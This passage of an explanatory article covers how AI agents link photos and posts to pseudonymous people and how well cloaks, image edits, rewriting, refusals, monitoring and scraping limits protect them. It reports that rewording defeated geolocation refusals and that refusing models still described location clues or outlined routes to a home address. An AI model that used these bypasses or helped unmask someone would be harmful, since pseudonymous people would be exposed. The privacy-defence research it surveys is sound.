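The search for aliases and social accounts matters most for pseudonymous people. If the match is correct, an agency could use a photograph of someone at a protest to find both their name and the accounts on which they criticise the government. However, InquiryIQ is still a prototype, and a list of the things it searches for does not show how often it finds them.

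Another company, Thomson Reuters, already markets an agent to investigators. Its *Professional-grade AI* advertises CLEAR Investigate as a system that plans and carries out the steps of an investigation, interprets and validates data, and suggests what to do next. These are the seller's claims, not test results. The product also keeps the source documents and a log of the agent's actions, which partly addresses the problem of wrong links. A supervisor who doubts an address can trace it to its source document, then to the decision that the document referred to this person, and withdraw any other findings that depended on that decision. Checking is the most laborious part of the work, so the log helps only if someone has the time and motive to read it.

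## Protections and how well they hold

An audit log helps only after an agent has gone wrong, but people who post under pseudonyms can remove evidence before anyone looks for it. Most protections weaken only one or two of the links between a username and a legal name, so how much they help Tarrick depends on what else she, her friends and her employer have published.

### Metadata, cropping and blurring

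Deleting the coordinates that a phone stores in a photo stops anyone from reading the location directly from the file. In 2012, a photo's metadata revealed the whereabouts of the software entrepreneur John McAfee, a case cited by Zhang and colleagues, who built the GEO-Detective agent. According to *GeoCloak* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), major platforms and operating systems have begun to delete location metadata by default. Critics complain that this overrides users who want to share that data, such as contributors to OpenBenches, a site that maps memorial benches.

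Deleting metadata does not protect against a model that analyses the picture itself, and altering the metadata made no real difference to o3's results in the GEO-Detective tests.

Cropping and blurring remove visible clues, but people have to know which ones matter. Zhang and Cheng suggest masking the most revealing features, which in their tests were stations, bus stops and text. The decisive clue is often easy to miss. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, a small floor sign in Khmer script places the picture in Cambodia.

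Even thorough editing leaves many location clues in a photograph. For *Not Where You Think*, researchers had a program find and paint over the revealing clues in 525 outdoor photographs. The share that GPT-5-mini placed within 1 km of the right spot fell from 17.0% to 10.9%, but the share within 25 km fell only from 48.4% to 44.0%. The remaining buildings, plants and road surfaces still suggested the region. Greyheron can crop a picture to the bird without losing anything her readers want, but a photograph of a harbour has to show the location.

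### Face cloaks

A face cloak is a faint pattern added to a photograph to make a recogniser compute the wrong embedding. It targets the link between a face and a name. The best-known cloak is Fawkes, which Shan, Wenger and colleagues published in 2020. Fawkes takes a photograph x and a picture x_T of somebody else, then looks for a small change δ that solves this problem:

minimise distance(Φ(x + δ), Φ(x_T)), subject to visible difference(x, x + δ) ≤ ρ

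Here Φ is the network that turns a face into an embedding, and ρ limits how noticeable the change to the photograph can be. In the earlier two-number example, the harbour photograph was at (0.9, 0.1), the staff portrait at (0.8, 0.2) and the stranger at (0.1, 0.9). A cloak might move the harbour photograph to (0.3, 0.7). Its distance from the staff portrait would then grow from 0.14 to 0.71, and the stranger would become the better match, at a distance of 0.28.

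LowKey, which Cherepanova, Goldblum and colleagues published in 2021, has no target face. It pushes the new embedding as far as possible from the old one, averaged over several recognisers so that the change has a better chance of fooling one it has never seen. In simplified form, it solves:

maximise average over models of ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖² ÷ ‖f(x)‖² − α × visible difference(x, x′)

The number α sets how heavily the program penalises visible changes to the picture. Both teams tested their tools against the commercial services of the time. They reported that Fawkes protected its users in every test and that LowKey cut the accuracy of Amazon's and Microsoft's face recognisers to below 1%.

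Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues explained why those results would not last in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (2021). Someone who uploads a cloaked picture can't change the cloak once a company has copied the file, but the company can keep the picture and try every recogniser that appears later. The researchers showed that newer recognisers could identify people in pictures cloaked against older ones, so a company could defeat Fawkes by waiting, even without knowing about it. A company that did know could succeed sooner by training a recogniser on cloaked pictures.

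Suppose there is a 20% chance each year that a new recogniser defeats a given cloak. After five years, the cloak has a 33% chance of still working (0.8⁵), and when it fails, it fails for every picture the company has stored. Improving the cloak helps only with pictures that people haven't uploaded yet.

Cloaks also have to cover every picture that could help a searcher identify the person. Tarrick can cloak her own uploads, but the hospital published her staff portrait and her cousin posts the family photographs. A cloak may still be worth using against someone searching with one particular service this month, but it's a poor choice for a person who needs to stay hidden for ten years.

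### Pictures that point to the wrong place

Researchers have applied the same idea to geolocation, with the same weakness. *GeoShield* (2025) adds faint changes to the parts of a picture that reveal most about the location. The changes have to fool commercial models, but users can't see how those models work inside. A program therefore designs the changes against a substitute model, and they may not work on the commercial ones.

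Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, make their changes inside an image generator as it redraws the photograph. The substitute is GeoCLIP, a model that gives pictures and coordinates embeddings in the same space. At each step t, the program nudges the picture x_t towards the embedding of a false location G′:

maximise cosine similarity(V(x_t), L(G′))

V is GeoCLIP's image encoder and L is its coordinate encoder. Two penalties keep surfaces smooth and edges in place. Three human judges rated the results above 4.85 out of 5 for naturalness.

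Two other methods change what the picture shows. GeoShift, the defence in *Not Where You Think*, lists features to keep, such as climate and terrain, then picks a distant place that looks similar and alters a few small clues to match it. In a photograph of a ship in San Diego, it changed the ship's name, the place names and the flag, and added a faint caption naming Sydney. GeoCloak uses two agents. One tries to work out where the picture was taken and lists the clues in it, and the other edits those clues or adds faint changes. A check rejects any edit that alters the main objects. The agents repeat this until the first gets the location wrong or the program reaches its limit.

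The table shows the percentage of pictures that a Google model located correctly before and after each defence. M-Attack is a general method for fooling vision models. The tests used different pictures, so only the last three rows can be compared directly.

| Defence | Model | Counted as correct | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Within 1 km | 18.2 | 3.0 |
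| Wang and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Within 25 km | 61.1 | 46.4 |
| GeoShift | Gemini 3 Flash | Within 1 km | 25.7 | 3.8 |
| GeoShift | Gemini 3 Flash | Within 25 km | 58.5 | 12.0 |
| GeoCloak | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Right city | 51.3 | 13.8 |
| *GeoShield* | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Right city | 51.3 | 33.2 |
| M-Attack | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Right city | 51.3 | 37.3 |

Wang and colleagues' method hides the street but often not the city. It would help someone whose town is already known and who wants to hide a home address, but it is less useful to Tarrick, whose town is itself a clue.

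Newer models weaken the older defences most. Averaged over all the models that Wu and colleagues tested, GeoShield removed 52% of the correct city guesses, but it removed only 35% against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model. GeoCloak's figures were 76% and 73%, although it used the older Gemini 2.5 Pro to plan its edits. This fits the argument that a cloak's faint pattern works only while models misread it. Once a sign has been edited to name a street in Sydney, later models can't recover the original name from it, though they can still make better use of the unedited details.

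Compression, which most platforms apply to uploads, hardly affects GeoShift. GPT-5-mini placed 2.5% of the edited pictures within 1 km both before and after compression. Wang and colleagues say that shrinking and compressing their pictures slightly strengthened the protection. The average error rose, but so did the share that Claude Opus 4.5 placed within 1 km, from none to 10%, or about 15 of the 150 pictures tested. A program that removes hidden changes from images weakened the protection more, raising Claude's share to 13%, compared with 20% for unprotected pictures.

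Even after GeoShift's edits, Gemini 3 Flash placed 20 of the 525 pictures (3.8%) within 1 km of their true location. About seven of these showed something too distinctive for small edits to disguise. In the other 13 or so, Gemini detected that the clues contradicted each other and disregarded the false ones. In a further test, the model was told about the defence and allowed three guesses, and at least one guess was within 1 km for 9.0% of the pictures. Some of the increase comes from the extra guesses.

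An account with many photographs needs consistent edits. At GeoShift's rate of 3.8%, the chance that a model correctly locates at least two of greyheron's ten pictures falls from the earlier 77% to about 5%. But if ten pictures of one sea wall point to ten different countries, a searcher will realise that someone has edited them. The researchers propose moving all pictures of a place to the same false location, but have not yet tested this. One original left unedited by mistake, or a caption that names the ferry, would defeat this protection.

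GeoShift takes about 36 seconds and costs about 6 cents per picture, while GeoCloak typically takes eight minutes and costs 32 cents. Both need the true location, so a user who relies on a commercial model has to give its provider the very information she wants to hide. A version that plans GeoShift's edits on the user's own computer halves the price, but the median error it causes is 229 km instead of 1,156 km. The bigger problem is that the edited picture is false. Birdwatchers use one another's photographs as records of what appeared where, and greyheron would be corrupting those records.

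### Rewriting posts

Rewriting posts to make them less distinctive makes it harder to link an account to its owner or to another account. Ordinary anonymisation software looks for names, addresses and numbers, so it would find nothing in tidepool's complaint about a ferry. Staab, Vero and colleagues had earlier shown how much models can infer from Reddit comments, and their *Large Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (2024) uses the same ability as a defence. One model guesses the writer's age, job and location from the text and gives its reasons. A second model rewrites the passages that revealed those facts, and the two steps are then repeated.

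The researchers tried this with 13 language models. The method protected the writers better than commercial anonymisation tools and damaged the text less. In a separate study, the 50 participants consistently preferred its versions.

They measured the damage by having a model judge whether the new text was readable, whether it kept the original meaning and whether it invented anything, and by counting the words it shared with the original. For example, tidepool writes, "The ferry was cancelled again, so I missed the start of my ward round," and the program changes this to, "My transport was cancelled again, so I missed the start of my shift." Ten of the original 14 words survive, or 71%. The loss hardly matters in a complaint about commuting. If tidepool were warning colleagues about what happens on ward rounds, the same edit would remove the point of the post, but the word-count score would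 not change.

Removing the details that identify a pseudonymous writer often makes the writing less useful to readers. For example, a pharmacist who writes about drug errors could call herself a "health worker" instead. If one resident in 1,000 is a pharmacist and one in 20 works in health care, this change removes 5.6 bits of identifying information and leaves 50 times as many candidates. But readers would no longer know that she is a pharmacist, which was their reason to believe her about drug errors.

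Several studies that Lermen and colleagues review found that sanitised text still carries revealing details. In their own Hacker News experiment, the agent still named 67% of the writers after a model had lightly edited the text to remove direct identifiers. The researchers deliberately left other clues in place, so rewriting text with Staab and colleagues' method should protect people better. Nobody has published a test of that method against an agent that searches the web for a name.

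### Separate accounts, deletion and opt-outs

Keeping separate accounts for separate subjects gives a searcher less to combine. In the film-forum test by Lermen and colleagues, users were much harder to match if they had mentioned few of the same films in both places. Having several accounts gives little protection by itself, because shared details, such as mentions of the same ferry, can still link them.

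Switching to a new account has the same weakness, as the test on divided Reddit histories showed. Someone who wants the new account to be safe has to drop the old name, stop writing about the old subjects, and give up the friends and reputation that made a lasting pseudonym worthwhile.

Deleting posts removes the evidence for every link at once, provided that nobody has copied them. A person can't find out whether a data broker, an archive or a former partner already has them. 爱范儿 recommends deleting unused accounts and tightening privacy settings, but adds that people can't control what others upload or foresee how someone will read a harmless post in ten years. Deleting old accounts is still among the easiest protections, and it helps against most searchers, who will have only what is online when they search.

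Opting out of a face-search service breaks the link between face and name in one company's index. This can work. I-XRAY, for example, failed to identify a reporter who had opted out of PimEyes. But the harbour photograph and the staff page stay online, and any other service can still index them. To opt out, the person also has to give a picture of her face to a company she doesn't trust with it.

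If the company then hides her by comparing new pictures with the one she supplied, the opt-out depends on the accuracy of the same face recognition. Suppose it fails to recognise her in 5% of pictures, perhaps because she is in profile or wearing sunglasses. If 50 pictures of her are online and the errors are independent, the chance that it misses at least one is 92%. She would have to keep searching for herself to find out whether it had.

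### Planting false details

Some people add false information, hoping to confuse searchers. The mass-profiling study by Paleka and colleagues included a small test of this. According to 爱范儿, one volunteer planted reversible details that other people were unlikely to notice. The volunteer thanked an invented girlfriend in a research paper's acknowledgements, changed a birth year and home town on social platforms, and shifted internship dates on LinkedIn.

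The agent compared sources and reported that its target was deliberately using mild obfuscation. Only the claimed girlfriend had any effect. The agent spent about 5% more of its budget checking whether she existed, or about $5 at the study's average of $100 per dossier.

A test on one volunteer can't show how well decoys work in general. The conditions also favoured the agent, which started with a legal name and could find many truthful sources about that person. An agent that has only tidepool's posts has no independent record of her life to check them against. If she gave a false town years ago and never contradicted it, the agent might search the wrong place. Keeping up that kind of decoy takes constant discipline and misleads friends and readers. A dossier that describes someone as concealing things could also look damning to an employer.

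### Refusals and less precise answers

AI companies can protect people who have never heard of any of these methods. Besides the rules on naming faces, some models decline to say where a photograph was taken. Wang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 answered 29% of direct requests for coordinates and a larger share of requests for an address. But in more than 94% of their refusals, Claude and GPT-5 still described the clues to the location in detail and left out only the final answer. Those clues might be enough for a searcher who knows the region. Rewording the requests got both models to answer every time.

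The owner of a picture can sometimes get a model to refuse to locate it by adding a visible notice that geolocation is prohibited. When Zhang and colleagues tested this, the share of pictures for which o3 gave no location rose from 33% to 94%, and the share for their agent, which also used o3, rose from 21% to 84%. The notice was far more effective than their other three defences. It is free to add, but it spoils the picture's appearance. It also works only if the model complies, so it would not stop a person or a specialised geolocation program.

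A company could also limit how precisely its model answers. Mendes, Chen and colleagues built a test for this, GPTGeoChat, for *Granular Privacy Control for Geolocation with Vision Language Models* (2024). They collected 1,000 conversations in which people asked GPT-4V where a picture was taken, and labelled each reply by whether it revealed a country, a city, a neighbourhood, a named place or exact coordinates. Other models then acted as moderators and had to flag any reply more precise than a set limit, such as "city".

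General-purpose models moderated replies well at the level of countries and cities. Replies with finer detail, such as the name of a restaurant, were the most dangerous and the hardest to catch, and a moderator apparently needed special training on labelled examples to handle them. A moderator also has to track the whole conversation, because one reply might mention a river and the next a tram line, which together could identify a street.

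Limiting how precisely a model locates a photograph gives real protection. In the earlier table of pharmacists, a model that named only the city would leave a searcher with 980 candidates instead of 13. It could still help most people who wonder where an old holiday photograph was taken.

Models refuse requests to profile people less consistently. Lin, Pi and colleagues write in *Consent-Based LLM-OSINT for Person Profile Compilation* that commercial assistants often refuse requests that resemble doxxing. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) tested ChatGPT with 17 requests aimed at individuals, including one to unmask an anonymous account. In one reply, ChatGPT outlined how an investigator would work towards a person's home address. When asked to sort people by their politics, it described suitable methods but declined to write a working program, a refusal that stops very few people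 who could use the description.

### Why harmless steps and open models limit these safeguards

Lermen and colleagues doubt that AI companies can block their deanonymisation method, because each stage looks like ordinary work. Forum moderators ask models to summarise a user's history, recruiters ask them to rank profiles, and shops compute embeddings to recommend products. A model given one of these tasks has no basis for refusing it, because nothing in the task shows that the next step is to identify the person behind a pseudonym.

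A company that monitors whole accounts has more information than a model answering one request. 虎嗅's *Anthropic报告揭示AI冒充真人* (2026) describes Anthropic's 154-page report on misuse that the company detected and acted on between December 2025 and August 2026. In one case, an operation linked to Iran used Claude to process large amounts of social media and select accounts for continued analysis. In another, a consultant to Mali's security services used Claude while developing a system to intercept communications.

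These cases show that monitoring can catch surveillance that refusals didn't prevent. Anthropic selected them because they were notable, so they don't show how much surveillance monitoring misses. Rare misuse is also hard to find without flagging many innocent people. Suppose 100 conversations in a million are attempts to unmask someone, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 90 real attempts and about 10,000 innocent conversations. Looking for patterns over weeks would make it easier to identify an operation that profiles thousands of people, but a former partner who asks about one woman leaves almost no pattern to find.

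Monitoring also means the company examines its customers' conversations, including those of journalists who have confidential sources and people who use a model to rewrite their own posts.

None of these protections applies to an open-weight model on a private computer. *Cheap Date?* (Francis, Bright and Gallacher, 2026) tested a different abuse, romance fraud, in a simulated online environment. The safeguards of the leading commercial models held, and the smallest open models weren't capable enough. Medium-sized open models were capable and didn't refuse, and they cut the cost of a scam by more than 90% compared with human labour. Profiling people might follow the same pattern, since it also takes sustained effort more than exceptional ability, but nobody seems to have run the equivalent test.

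Open models are less effective for avoiding safeguards when the task is locating photographs. Wang and colleagues write that they tested only commercial models because open ones can't yet locate users' pictures precisely. They cite research from 2025 for this, and open models have improved since.

Paleka and colleagues have called for models to be tested for profiling before release. The tests could follow the format of their own study, asking a model questions about consenting volunteers and recording how many it answers and at what price. For a commercial model, a bad result could lead the company to add monitoring or hold back some tools. Testing matters more for an open-weight model, because its developer can't impose such restrictions on copies people have already downloaded.

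### Limits on scraping

Websites can protect their users by making it harder to collect posts in bulk. Lermen and colleagues suggest limiting how fast anyone can request data, detecting automated collection and restricting mass exports. These measures hinder the search for an unknown account because it requires a large pool of candidates. If a site showed each visitor at most 500 accounts a day, one visitor would need about six months to gather the 89,000 in the LinkedIn experiment.

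Limits do much less against someone who has a short list of candidates. Tarrick's former partner, or an agent with 13 pharmacists to check, needs only a few dozen pages and would look like any other visitor. Limits also don't protect posts that somebody has already copied, a problem they share with face cloaks. Sites could reduce this problem by showing less, for example by hiding posts after a year or letting members close their history to strangers. Many sites would be reluctant to do so because people often come to a forum for its old answers.

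### What restrictions cost honest users

Journalists locate photographs to check, for example, whether a picture of a bombed street shows the city named in the caption. A model that refuses all location questions denies them this help, which small newsrooms need most because they have no specialists. Edited pictures are a worse problem. A reporter who trusted a picture edited with GeoShift would publish the wrong place, while one who spotted the contradictions might dismiss a witness's genuine photograph as a fake, when the witness had only been trying to hide where she lived.

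Limits on scraping hinder people who study influence campaigns, because showing that one group runs 200 accounts requires comparing them all. The same limits would also have obstructed the research that measured these risks. Lermen and colleagues could calculate recall in a pool of 89,000 accounts only because they could collect them. An exemption for approved researchers would preserve such work, but the platform would then decide who may study it.

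People who suspect fraud have the strongest complaint, and AI is making their position harder. 虎嗅 reports that a Chinese studio investigated by Anthropic ran more than 20 dating apps, where over 4,700 AI personas exchanged messages with at least 25,000 real users in two weeks. A human employee could step in when a user asked for a video call, so a live face no longer proved that the same person had written the messages. If scams become 90% cheaper, many more people will need to check whom they are talking to.

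Someone who has lost money may need a legal name, which a court or the police can demand from the platform through a process that is slow but leaves a record. Someone who is only suspicious usually needs less. They may only need to learn that a profile picture belongs to a model in another country, or that the view from a supposed flat in Leeds shows a tropical city. An assistant could answer both questions without naming anyone or identifying a street. If Tarrick's former partner asked the same assistant about greyheron's harbour, the answer would narrow his search to about 980 pharmacists.
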